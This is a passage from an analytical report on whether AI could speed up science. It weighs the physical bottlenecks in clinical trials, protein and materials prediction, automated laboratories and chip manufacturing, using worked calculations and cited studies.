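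Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed eight senior researchers, who doubted the future figures. Besides their doubts about carrying out experiments, all seven who answered thought a 100-fold speed-up was too high for designing them, and seven of eight thought it was too high for forming hypotheses. They found large gains more believable for administrative work. Four of seven considered the figure plausible for ethics approval, and four of eight considered it plausible for writing manuscripts. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit.

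Some of their reasons were biological. One researcher said that "the blood sampling of 200 individuals" takes a definite time, and another had studied an effect three months after treatment. Other doubts concerned hypotheses and experimental design, which are reasoning tasks that better AI might well speed up. The eight people were judging their own past projects, so their answers are good evidence about where time went but weaker evidence about what a future AI could do.

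Amdahl's law turns these figures into a speed-up for the whole project. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the time is physical work and 30% is cognitive:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.70 ÷ 25 + 0.30 ÷ 100) ≈ 32

Now suppose that a tenth of the original time is biological waiting that nobody can shorten, which leaves 60% for the physical work that robots can speed up:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.10 + 0.60 ÷ 25 + 0.30 ÷ 100) ≈ 8

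The 70% share is much higher than the 27% that the eight researchers reported for their own projects, but which of the two figures is used matters less than it seems.

| Physical share of the project | Speed-up with no fixed waiting | Speed-up if a tenth of the time is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 32 times | 7.9 times |
| 27% | 55 times | 8.8 times |

With a tenth of the time fixed, even infinitely fast robots and reasoning could make the project at most ten times faster. Clinical trials have a larger fixed share. The year of treatment takes up about a third of rentosertib's Phase 3 trial, so speeding up everything else would make that trial at most three times faster.

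### Whether trials could be smaller, shorter or fewer

Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that AI would reduce the number of experiments or replace some with simulation. People who expect faster progress base much of their hope on that possibility. Drug development has plenty of waste to remove, since about 94% of drugs that enter trials fail.

Better candidates would mean fewer failed trials, and they could also make the successful ones smaller. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial that compares a drug with a placebo needs roughly this many patients in each group:

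patients per group = 16 × (spread ÷ effect)²

The effect is the drug's average benefit, and the spread is how much patients' results vary, measured by the standard deviation. If the effect is a quarter of the spread, each group needs 256 patients. If a better drug doubles the effect, 64 patients in each group are enough. Recruiting a quarter as many patients could shorten a three-year trial like rentosertib's, which includes one year of treatment, to about a year and a half if recruitment takes up most of the other two years.

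Safety sets a separate minimum on the number of people tested. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, doctors can be fairly confident that it affects fewer than one person in a thousand, but they can't rule out anything much rarer. About 15,000 people received the vaccine in Moderna's large trial, which did not reveal that it occasionally causes inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men. Doctors recognised the link only after millions of people had been vaccinated. A more effective drug doesn't reduce the number of people needed to find a rare harm, although regulators could approve it sooner and keep watching for harm afterwards.

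Trials can also end sooner if doctors measure an early sign of benefit instead of waiting for the benefit itself. Blood tests for HIV show within weeks whether a drug is suppressing the virus, so researchers don't have to wait for patients to develop AIDS. AI could find more signs like this by searching medical records and laboratory data. But people have to check that changing the sign helps patients. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were known to predict sudden death. A large trial then found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

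Antibody levels later helped regulators judge COVID-19 vaccines, because the large trials of 2020 and follow-up studies had linked those levels to protection. In August 2022 the FDA authorised boosters against new variants without waiting for another trial that counted illnesses. It relied largely on antibody data and the original vaccines' safety record. As with nuclear weapons, years of expensive tests had made it possible to skip later ones, provided the new product stayed close to the old.

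The most ambitious proposal is to simulate patients. A model trained on the records of past patients could predict how each person in a trial would have fared without the drug, so fewer people would need to receive a placebo. This would help most with a disease like pulmonary fibrosis, where small placebo groups give uncertain results. Predicting the effect of a new drug is much harder. Robert Nelsen, a biotechnology investor quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, expects AI to transform the industry, but only with regulatory reform and more data from cells and populations. Some of those data already exist for drugs that act on familiar proteins. But before rentosertib, nobody had measured what blocking TNIK does to the lungs of people with fibrosis, so researchers would have had no human results to check a simulation against.

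## Proteins, materials and automated laboratories

Researchers rarely have patient data on a new drug target, but biologists had decades of measurements of protein shapes. In 2020 a program called AlphaFold used those measurements to predict the shapes of other proteins, often within minutes. Chemists have a similarly large archive for inorganic crystals, but predictions of new materials have saved much less laboratory work.

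### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but determining the shape takes an experiment. In X-ray crystallography, for example, they grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the shape from the pattern of scattered rays. Determining a single structure takes months to years of effort, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021).

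AlphaFold, which Jumper and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. It first finds similar proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably close. A neural network trained on measured structures uses these patterns to predict the position of each atom, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

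Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested programs that predict protein structures. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains that contestants predict structures other groups are still measuring, so nobody can look up the answers. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, leaving out the worst 5% of each protein. That is less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms. The next best method's error was 2.8 ångströms.

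AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 and held about 170,000 experimentally determined structures by 2020. At a commonly used average of $100,000 per structure, repeating those experiments would cost about $17 billion. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) credits them as a foundation of AlphaFold's success. AlphaFold therefore depends on past physical experiments, as the nuclear weapons codes depend on measurements from a thousand past explosions.

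A predicted protein shape is now good enough for many purposes. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that decades of experiments had covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, while AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58%. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins from many species, but this didn't save 200 million experiments, since nobody would have paid for most of those experiments.

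AlphaFold also shortens some of the experiments that biologists still do. Calculating a protein's structure from X-ray scattering requires knowing both how strong the scattered rays are and how their waves line up, but the detector records only their strength. Crystallographers often needed further experiments to recover the missing information. They still have to grow the crystal, but they can skip these further experiments if they start with a good guess at the protein's shape. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold has supplied such a guess even in cases where every measured structure had failed as a starting point.

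Some questions about proteins still require a measurement. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared predicted structures directly with X-ray data. Many matched closely, but some predictions with high confidence scores placed parts of the protein at the wrong angle or got local details wrong. The predictions also left out drugs and other molecules that attach to a protein and can change its shape. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the structures of many proteins with such molecules attached, but a drug company still has to test whether its molecule binds and what it then does in a cell.

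### GNoME's crystals and the A-Lab's claims

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that a program called GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new inorganic crystals, a class that includes the metal oxides in batteries. GNoME estimates a crystal's energy, and chemists call a crystal stable if it cannot lower its energy by splitting into other compounds. About 381,000 of the predictions remained stable when DeepMind compared them with one another and with known crystals.

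Chemists have made very few of the crystals that AI has predicted. *From prediction to realization*, a 2026 review, reports that AI had identified millions of stable structures and that chemists had made several hundred of them at the time of publication.

On the day DeepMind published GNoME, a group in Berkeley, California, described a robotic laboratory that might close this gap. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) originally reported that their A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. The lab ran about 21 experiments a day, according to Chemistry World.

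The A-Lab makes powders. Software proposes ingredients and a temperature by analogy with recipes from about 24,000 publications. Robots mix the ingredients, heat them in one of four furnaces and grind up the product. An X-ray machine records a pattern that depends on the crystals in the powder, and other software uses the pattern to identify the compounds. If the target compound makes up less than half of the product, the A-Lab tries other recipes, using its record of which ingredients reacted with each other.

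Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon criticised the analysis on social media and then helped re-examine all the results. Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They checked 43 compounds, including two that the Berkeley group had obtained with extra manual work.

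Most of the problems involved disorder. In the predicted crystals, each element had its own fixed positions, but in a real crystal two similar elements can share positions at random. Chemists often already know the disordered version. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered compounds. X-rays may not reveal the difference, because elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter them similarly. In other cases, a mixture of known compounds explained the X-ray pattern better than the target did.

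The Berkeley group replied with a correction to its paper. *Author Correction*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, says that "new materials" meant materials new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. The group removed one compound because the software's training data had included it by mistake. They reanalysed the other 40 successes by hand, confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. The corrected result is 36 out of 57, or 63%. Two reviews of the field, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* and *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, still give the original figure of 41 out of 58.

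The correction drops the claim of discovery, but the two groups still count successes differently. Szymanski and colleagues accept a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues would often call it a known compound. The A-Lab showed that robots can make many compounds without a recipe for them, which is useful even if people had made some of them before.

### Why prediction worked better for proteins

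The number of examples doesn't explain the difference. The main archive of inorganic crystals has about 200,000 entries, slightly more than the Protein Data Bank had in 2020.

Protein data are easier to learn from than crystal data. Nearly all proteins consist of the same 20 amino acids, and evolution has produced many related versions of each protein for AlphaFold to compare. Crystals can combine dozens of elements in many proportions, and they have no evolutionary relatives to compare. GNoME also learned from calculated energies, which can be wrong. Szymanski and colleagues trace three of the A-Lab's 17 clear failures to probable errors in such calculations.

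Protein predictions are also easier to check. CASP's judges could compare AlphaFold's answers with structures that experimenters had just measured. To check a prediction about a new crystal, somebody has to make it and then rule out every known compound that might explain the result. The A-Lab relied on X-ray patterns alone, although chemists normally also measure which elements a new material contains. Better software could have avoided some of the A-Lab's mistakes, because the X-ray patterns already matched known compounds, but the four inconclusive cases need a different measurement.

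The most important difference is that cells already make the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold predicts, whereas a predicted crystal may never have existed. Its calculated energy is not enough for a chemist to work out how to make it. The Berkeley group behind the A-Lab started with 432 suitable candidates, found 146 that should survive in air, and chose 57 whose ingredients were easy to get. Calculated stability had no clear relation to whether the A-Lab succeeded, but the group had picked only targets calculated to be stable or nearly stable. Eleven of the 17 failures involved reactions that were too slow. Staff later made two of those 11 materials by regrinding the powder and heating it to a higher temperature.

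A lab may make a material that turns out to be useless. The A-Lab checked which crystals its powders contained but not whether the powders would work in a battery or other device. Many of its successful samples also contained large amounts of other compounds.

### How an automated laboratory chooses an experiment

The A-Lab is an example of an automated laboratory, also called a self-driving laboratory. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle that such laboratories share:

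1. Software builds a model from the results so far.
2. It uses the model to choose the next experiment.
3. It converts that choice into instructions for the robots.
4. The robots carry out the experiment.
5. Instruments measure the result, and software analyses it.
6. The software updates the model, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose a laboratory wants to find which of nine furnace settings between 600°C and 1,000°C gives the purest product. It first tests 600, 800 and 1,000°C, which give purities of 20%, 60% and 40%. Its software predicts the purity at other settings by fitting a parabola through the best result and the nearest result on either side. Because predictions are less certain far from any measurement, the software adds one percentage point to a setting's predicted purity for every 10°C between that setting and the nearest measurement. It then chooses the setting with the highest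 total.

| Setting | Purity predicted by the model | Bonus for uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650°C | 36 | 5 | 41 |
| 700°C | 48 | 10 | 58 |
| 750°C | 56 | 5 | 61 |
| 850°C | 61 | 5 | 66 |
| 900°C | 58 | 10 | 68 |
| 950°C | 51 | 5 | 56 |

The model predicts the purest product at 850°C, but the laboratory tries 900°C first because the prediction there is less certain. That sample is 75% pure. After the model is updated, 850°C has the highest total, at 79, and a sample made at that temperature is 78% pure. No untested setting now has a total above 78, so the search ends after five experiments instead of nine.

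Choosing experiments this way requires fewer of them but can take longer than testing every setting. The search takes three rounds because the fourth and fifth experiments each depend on earlier results. If each firing takes a day and the laboratory has one furnace that holds one sample, the search takes five days and testing all nine settings takes nine. With nine such furnaces, the laboratory could test every setting in one day, but the search would still take three. However, testing everything is rarely possible. For example, ten variables with nine settings each have about 3.5 billion combinations.

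### Fewer experiments and faster experiments

When equipment is the bottleneck, an automated laboratory can gain in two ways, and the gains multiply:

speed-up = reduction in the number of experiments × increase in experiments per day

The median sixfold gain that Adesiji and colleagues found in their 2025 review measures only the reduction in the number of experiments. If one recipe in a hundred is good enough, 69 random picks give about an even chance of finding one, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about a half. With a sixfold gain, the software would need about 12. The gains tended to be larger in searches with more variables. The software's lead over random picking was greatest after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then shrank as random picking caught up.

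Of the 33 gains the review lists, only seven come from laboratories that physically carried out both searches, while 19 come from replaying old experiments and seven from computer models. The physical comparisons have a median gain of 18, so the replays don't seem to have inflated the overall figure. But three of the seven physical comparisons come from one group's work on tough structures, and none compared the software with a human expert.

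In *A Mobile Robotic Chemist*, Burger, Maffettone and colleagues had a wheeled robot search for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. The robot did 688 experiments in eight days. It was 43 times faster than a person, according to a comparison with manual work by Hebenstreit and colleagues.

The robot ran about 5.4 batches of 16 samples a day, while a person ran two experiments a day with one sample each. The 43-fold gain therefore comes from running 16 times as many samples per batch and 2.7 times as many batches per day. If a person could also prepare 16 samples in half a day, the robot would be only 2.7 times faster, and part of that gain comes from working through the night.

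Neither kind of gain makes a reaction run faster. The A-Lab's four furnaces can hold 32 samples, but every batch takes over two hours to warm to 300°C and later spends four hours at full temperature before it cools. With more furnaces, the lab could process more samples at once, but each batch would take just as long. Szymanski and colleagues think longer heating, with pauses to regrind the powder, could have made purer products, so the A-Lab gave up some purity for speed.

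### GPT-5 and cheaper protein production

Most automated laboratories use specialised software to choose among settings, but a language model can also read papers and suggest new ingredients. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how GPT-5, a model from August 2025, designed experiments for a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply from a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals, without growing living cells.

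After six rounds over six months, the cost had fallen to $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 of the best published method. The cheapest mixture cost about 23% less per litre and produced 27% more protein. OpenAI reports a total of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, gives the same total but reports 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates for the six rounds.

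It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's choices. Between the third and fourth rounds, staff improved the DNA and the cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, tools for analysing data and the paper describing the best published method. The results then improved sharply, but Smith and colleagues did not test these changes separately. They also did not run a comparable search with human experts or simpler software, so the project doesn't show how many experiments GPT-5 saved.

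For the first three rounds, another language model played a senior scientist and graded the designs before the robots tested them. The best mixtures came from high-graded and low-graded designs alike, which suggests that the grades were a poor guide to what would work.

The reactions account for little of the six months. Most mixtures incubated for 20 hours, so if all the plates in each round had incubated together, incubation for six rounds would have taken only five days. Much of the remaining time probably went on preparing materials, running plates through the machines and improving the procedure. More equipment and better planning could shorten that work, and the last three rounds took only two months.

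Yields also varied with the container and the protein. The cheapest mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the tiny wells that the robots used for most tests, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture in the wells. Staff therefore retested promising mixtures in tubes by hand. When they tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, it made clearly visible amounts of only six.

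People still did much of the work around the experiments. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions and prepared and loaded the materials. Only two of GPT-5's 480 plate designs had fundamental flaws.

### Work that is hard to automate

Both laboratories repeat a few procedures on small, similar samples, but many scientists don't work this way. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do physical research, visiting their workplaces where possible. Most used AI for programming, planning or writing, but very little for the physical work itself.

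Physical experiments limit digital labour partly because they rely on tacit skill, which people can use but cannot easily put into words. One researcher can tell about 15 chimpanzees apart by sight. Another, who tests robots in deserts and on volcanoes, could not describe a robot's movements to ChatGPT well enough to get help with a fault. A company that grows tiny clumps of living tissue discussed using AI to place them under a microscope but decided that a person was more reliable. A person who drops a pipette knows without instructions to replace it and perhaps change gloves.

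Some experiments are also too valuable to risk. One neuroscientist's group spends six months training rats and three months building electronic implants, and each implant surgery takes 8 to 16 hours. A mistake can kill the rat and waste that work. Researchers who make fuel capsules for nuclear fusion depend on scarce time at a shared laser. One of them gave the example of having only ten chances to take a measurement and no way to replace a failed one.

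Robots are poorly suited to one-off tasks because they take work to set up. If setup takks 40 hours and the robot then saves an hour per run, the task has to recur more than 40 times to be worth automating. If an AI cut the setup to one hour of a person's time, automation would be worthwhile after the second run, provided the robot was dexterous enough. Cheap digital labour could therefore extend automation to tasks that recur much less often.

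Several of the barriers limit access to a chatbot. Clean rooms ban phones and laptops, Wi-Fi can disturb recordings from a rat's brain, and a field researcher wearing muddy gloves prefers a clipboard. Built-in screens or rugged equipment could overcome many of these problems. The interviews are also weaker evidence about future robots than about present work. Many of the 12 interviewees were students or early in their careers, most were judging chatbots rather than robots, and Hou and colleagues could not watch the most delicate procedures.

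AI might save time in such laboratories by preventing mistakes. One biochemist's work was delayed by weeks when a colleague left an incubator door open and ruined an experiment. She imagined a system that would notice the open door and sound an alarm. If a nine-month experiment fails a third of the time and the failure appears only at the end, a success takes 13.5 months on average. Halving the failure rate would cut that to 10.8 months without speeding up any of the steps.

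Better monitoring would not give the fusion researchers more time on the laser. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to progress unevenly across science, partly because some experiments need rare materials or scarce facilities like this laser. They also point out that physical measurements can become much cheaper. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, largely because newer machines read millions of DNA fragments at once.

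## Chip factories

Newer DNA sequencers cut costs by working in parallel, and chip factories do this on a much larger scale. They print billions of transistors at once, and hoists on overhead rails carry the silicon between machines. An advanced chip still takes about four months to make. Chip production also affects how much digital labour exists, because AI runs on chips. Two of Forethought's three feedback loops depend on making better chips or more of them.

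### From bare wafer to finished chip

A chip factory makes many copies of one design on a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across, building up the circuits in layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, shine light through a patterned mask, wash away part of the film, and change the wafer where the film is gone. An advanced wafer may go through this printing step, called lithography, 80 or more times, according to IEEE's *Semiconductor device manufacture*. The whole process takes 600 to 1,000 steps or more, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*.

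The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines.

A wafer of 2-nanometre chips, the latest generation, typically spends 120 days in the factory, as van Gerven (2025) reports in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*. Assembling and testing the chips can add four to eight weeks, according to ECIA, an electronics trade association.

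Wafers spend much of this time waiting. They travel in lots of 25, and no wafer leaves a machine until the whole lot is done. A lithography machine may need only a minute per wafer, but a lot can take 45 minutes to get through it and then has to queue for the next machine. A simple rule gives the average time in the factory:

time in factory = lots in the factory ÷ lots started per month

A factory that holds 12,000 lots and starts 4,000 a month takes three months to finish each one. Holding fewer lots would shorten the queues, but machines would stand idle at times and the factory would make fewer chips, so factories accept the longer wait.

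Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, plans to process wafers one at a time instead of in batches. It aims to finish them in 50 days, or 15 for urgent lots. If it meets the 15-day target, the physical work on a wafer can take at most an eighth of the usual 120 days. However, some machines will process fewer wafers and the equipment costs more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*.

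Building an advanced chip factory usually takes two to four years and costs $10 billion to $25 billion. Rapidus broke ground in September 2023, received its first EUV machine in December 2024 and started its first lot of wafers in June 2025, according to Converge Digest. That was fast, but the company does not plan mass production until 2027.

### How many rounds fit into a year

Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one chip in 1,000, 37% of the chips would survive them all. If each step ruined one in 10,000, 90% would survive.

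To raise the yield, engineers run wafers through the factory, test the chips, trace the faults to their causes, adjust the process and run more wafers. Tracing a fault is hard because a change to one step can cause a defect 300 steps later, and because contamination, a drifting machine and uneven material can produce similar faults. AI can speed up the analysis, but engineers still have to run new wafers to find out whether an adjustment worked.

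The number of full rounds in a year is 365 divided by the number of days one round takes. The table covers two cases, one where analysing the results takes two weeks and one where it takes no time.

| Time to make the wafers | Rounds a year with two weeks of analysis | Rounds a year with instant analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days (typical) | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 50 days (Rapidus target) | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| 15 days (Rapidus target for urgent lots) | 12.6 | 24.3 |

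Instant analysis adds only about a tenth more rounds when the factory takes 120 days per round, but nearly doubles them when it takes 15 days. Faster reasoning therefore becomes more valuable once the factory is faster.

Engineers can also learn from partly finished wafers. Rapidus reported working transistors 12 days after starting its first lot, which was possible because factories make the transistors first and add most of the wiring later. At 12 days each, 30 of these partial runs, called short loops, fit into a year. But a short loop cannot reveal a fault that appears only hundreds of steps later, and some faults appear only when a factory runs at high volume.

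Running test lots in parallel lets engineers learn far more from each round, but it doesn't increase the number of rounds they can run one after another. A factory can start a test lot every week, and engineers can treat each of the 25 wafers in a lot slightly differently. But by the time the first lot is finished, 17 more are already on their way through the factory, so the results come too late to change the early steps of those lots.

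Futurum Group's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* says reaching a commercial yield takes three to six months for older generations of chip and about a year for advanced ones. Only three full rounds of 120 days fit in a year, so factories presumably already rely heavily on short loops and parallel lots. An AI that chose adjustments well enough to need two full rounds instead of three would save more than four months, while making the analysis instant in all three rounds would save only six weeks.

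### Why EUV took more than 30 years

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, printed the first images with extreme ultraviolet light in the mid-1980s. Chipmakers did not use it for large-scale production until about 2019.

Much of the delay came from physical problems. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, and less than 3% is left after ten mirrors, so the light source has to be extremely bright. ASML's machines make the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. Around 2012 the sources produced roughly 10 watts, but factories needed about 250. ASML demonstrated 250 watts in 2017. Engineers reached that power by building sources, running them and finding out what failed.

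Doubts and funding problems also caused delays. Many of Kinoshita's colleagues doubted his first results. The US government stopped funding EUV research at its national laboratories in 1996, and the work continued because Intel organised a group of companies to pay for it. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, agreed to put about €1.4 billion into ASML's research. Until EUV was ready, chipmakers could keep using the older light and print a single layer in two or more exposures. This slowed production, but it was safer because it didn't depend on a machine that might never work.

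Better theorists could have made the case for EUV sooner and might have improved the design of the light source. It is hard to say how many years that would have saved, because nobody could be confident that a 250-watt source would work until one had run reliably.

Chipmakers are now making a similar choice about high-NA EUV, a version that prints finer detail. ASML recorded sales of four high-NA machines in 2025. TSMC plans to start using them in 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on TSMC's October 2026 investor call.

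### A Samsung engineer's estimate

An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory in the United States has estimated what would happen if AI did all office work on computers at ten times human speed. The world's capacity to make advanced chips would grow by 16.8% to 18.2% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 14%. After three years, capacity would be 8% to 11% higher than without the AI. Adding capable humanoid robots would not change the conclusion.

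The 14% comes from SEMI (2025), the trade association for companies that supply chip factories. It forecast that capacity for chips of the 7-nanometre generation and newer would grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. The engineer then raised that growth rate by 20% to 30%, and calls this increase a guess based on experience and public information. The guess rests on several premises that can be checked separately.

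One premise is that ASML can't expand quickly. The engineer gives ASML's output of EUV machines as about 65 a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. ASML's reports show the yearly figure is right. The table leaves out high-NA machines and combines sales from ASML's *Financial performance* with plans ASML (2026) announced in July.

| Year | EUV machines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | Sold |
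| 2025 | 44 | Sold |
| 2026 | About 65 | Planned |
| 2027 | About 85 | Planned |
| 2028 | About 110 | Under study |

Raising a growth rate by 30% means adding 30% more capacity each year than before. If capacity grows steadily by 14% a year, the amount added each year also grows by 14%, or by 30% over two years. ASML's output would grow by 69% between 2026 and 2028, which is 30% above that trend. Strong demand could therefore produce an increase as large as the top of the engineer's range for this one machine, without an AI that does all office work. The effect on wafers may be smaller, since newer chips need more EUV exposures and factories need many other machines.

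ASML until recently took about 22 weeks to build and test an EUV machine, and it is trying to reduce that to 15 or 16, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. It is dropping some tests, giving clean-room space to production instead of research, and clearing bottlenecks at suppliers. At that pace, the same clean rooms could produce about 40% more machines if space were the only limit. Most of these changes involve planning, which digital labour could help with. ASML already uses AI to find the best order for its production steps, but it has not reported how much of the time saved came from AI.

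The premise still holds in a weaker form. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* reports 5,100 suppliers, and a shortage at any important one can delay a machine. The engineer said it would count against the estimate if ASML went from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. The plan under study for 2028 would reach only about 110.

Another premise is that engineers must run real wafers to raise yields. This is well supported, because many interactions between steps are poorly understood and sensors miss some of the signals. But the number of rounds a better analyst would need doesn't follow from this, and most of the 120 days each round takes are not physically necessary.

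The engineer also argues that robots would add little, because chip factories are already automated apart from maintenance and repair, and people can learn entry-level technician jobs in 8 to 10 weeks. This argument is convincing for running a factory, but less convincing for building factories and the machines inside them, which still takes a lot of manual work.

### More computing from the same wafers

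The estimate counts wafers, but AI companies need computing power:

computing made per year = wafers × working chips per wafer × computing per chip

If wafer production grows by 14% a year and the computing obtained from each wafer grows by 30%, total computing grows by 48%. Raising wafer growth to 18% would increase total growth to 53%, while doubling the improvement per wafer to 60% would increase it to 82%. AI could therefore have a large effect on the supply of computing even if the engineer is right about wafers.

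Some of the improvement could come from machines that factories already own. An ASML manager told Semiconductor Engineering that the company's older type of lithography machine had gone from 100 wafers an hour to 275. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reports that sales of upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter, although ASML normally counts servicing in the same category. Raising a factory's yield from 60% to 90% would also give it 50% more working chips, but reaching 100% would then add only another 11%.

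Better chip designs have no such ceiling, and designing them is mostly digital labour. A chip for a particular purpose takes about three years from concept to shipment, according to Ishimaru of Rapidus. Suppose this includes one prototype run and one production run, each with four months in the factory and six weeks of assembly and testing. The physical work then takes 11 months, which leaves 25 for design and checking. Doing the design and checking ten times faster would cut the total from 36 months to 13.5. Companies could then release new designs more than twice as often, provided the factories had room for more prototypes.

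AI might also find simpler ways to make a chip. EUV simplified the process by letting one exposure replace several exposures with the older light. Before factories adopted EUV, ASML expected it to shorten the production of 7-nanometre chips by at least a month. Fewer steps mean shorter rounds of yield improvement, fewer chances to ruin a chip and less equipment per wafer. But a new process starts with a low yield, so the factory has to repeat the rounds of yield improvement.

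The other way to beat the estimate is to spend far more money, and spending is already rising. SEMI now expects spending on equipment for factories that use 30-centimetre wafers to rise by 31% in 2026 to $149 billion, and to reach $227 billion by 2029, according to Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026). It also expects 23 new factories or production lines to start up in 2027, compared with 13 in 2026. These figures include memory and older kinds of chip, and spending can rise because machines get more expensive, but the 14% forecast from June 2025 probably still understates how fast advanced capacity is growing.

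### What AI hardware was short of in late 2026

An AI computer needs processors, memory, packaging to join them, electricity and a building. Whichever is scarcest limits how many computers can run. If there were enough processors for ten million computers, power for nine million and memory for eight million, only eight million could run, and making more processors would not increase that number.

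**Processors and lithography.** TSMC makes processors for Nvidia and AMD, the leading designers of AI chips. 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that TSMC said in October it expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, and that manufacturing equipment was also scarce. TSMC's capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year. 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that the company now has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to 张, and expects its output of 2-nanometre chips to double in 2027. Customers also keep raising their orders, so TSMC's chairman could not say whether the gap between supply and demand would grow or shrink.

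TSMC raised its forecast for sales growth in 2026 to 44% but left its investment budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), possibly because it could not have bought many more machines that year. By July, customers had booked nearly all of ASML's output of EUV lithography machines through 2027, according to Euronext's *ASML raises 2026 forecast*. In October, ASML said its planned output would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, as reported in Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026).

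**Memory.** AI processors need large amounts of fast memory, which other companies make in separate factories. AI has taken so much of the supply that phones and computers have become more expensive. SEMI (2026) expects memory makers to spend more than $50 billion on equipment in 2026 and nearly $80 billion in 2029. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make most of the world's memory, also buy lithography machines from ASML, so a shortage of those machines can limit production of both processors and memory at the same time.

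**Packaging.** Manufacturers mount processors and memory side by side in one package so that data can move between them quickly. TSMC now mass-produces packages with five times the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and is developing versions with 9 and 14 times that area. It plans 13 plants in Taiwan over the next few years for advanced chips and packaging, and five or six more abroad. These plans suggest that packaging has to expand along with chip production, but they don't show which is scarcer.

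TSMC says that demand for its chips exceeds supply even after it allows for how much electricity its customers can get, how fast they can build data centres and whether they can pay. It sent a team to the United States to check on power and construction there. If TSMC is right, chips were a tighter limit than electricity for the industry as a whole, although individual data centres may still have been waiting for power. TSMC made the statement while investors were selling chip shares, so it had a reason to sound confident. But it would also lose a lot of money if it built factories to make chips that its customers didn't have the power to run.

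One response to the shortage is Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk is building in Texas. ASML has included Terafab's needs in its expansion plans, so Terafab will compete with existing chipmakers for the same machines. TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, on the condition that TSMC runs the factory. A new owner can pay for a building and order equipment, but reaching a good yield also takes experience, which TSMC has built up over many generations of chips.

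## Whether better reasoning can replace experiments

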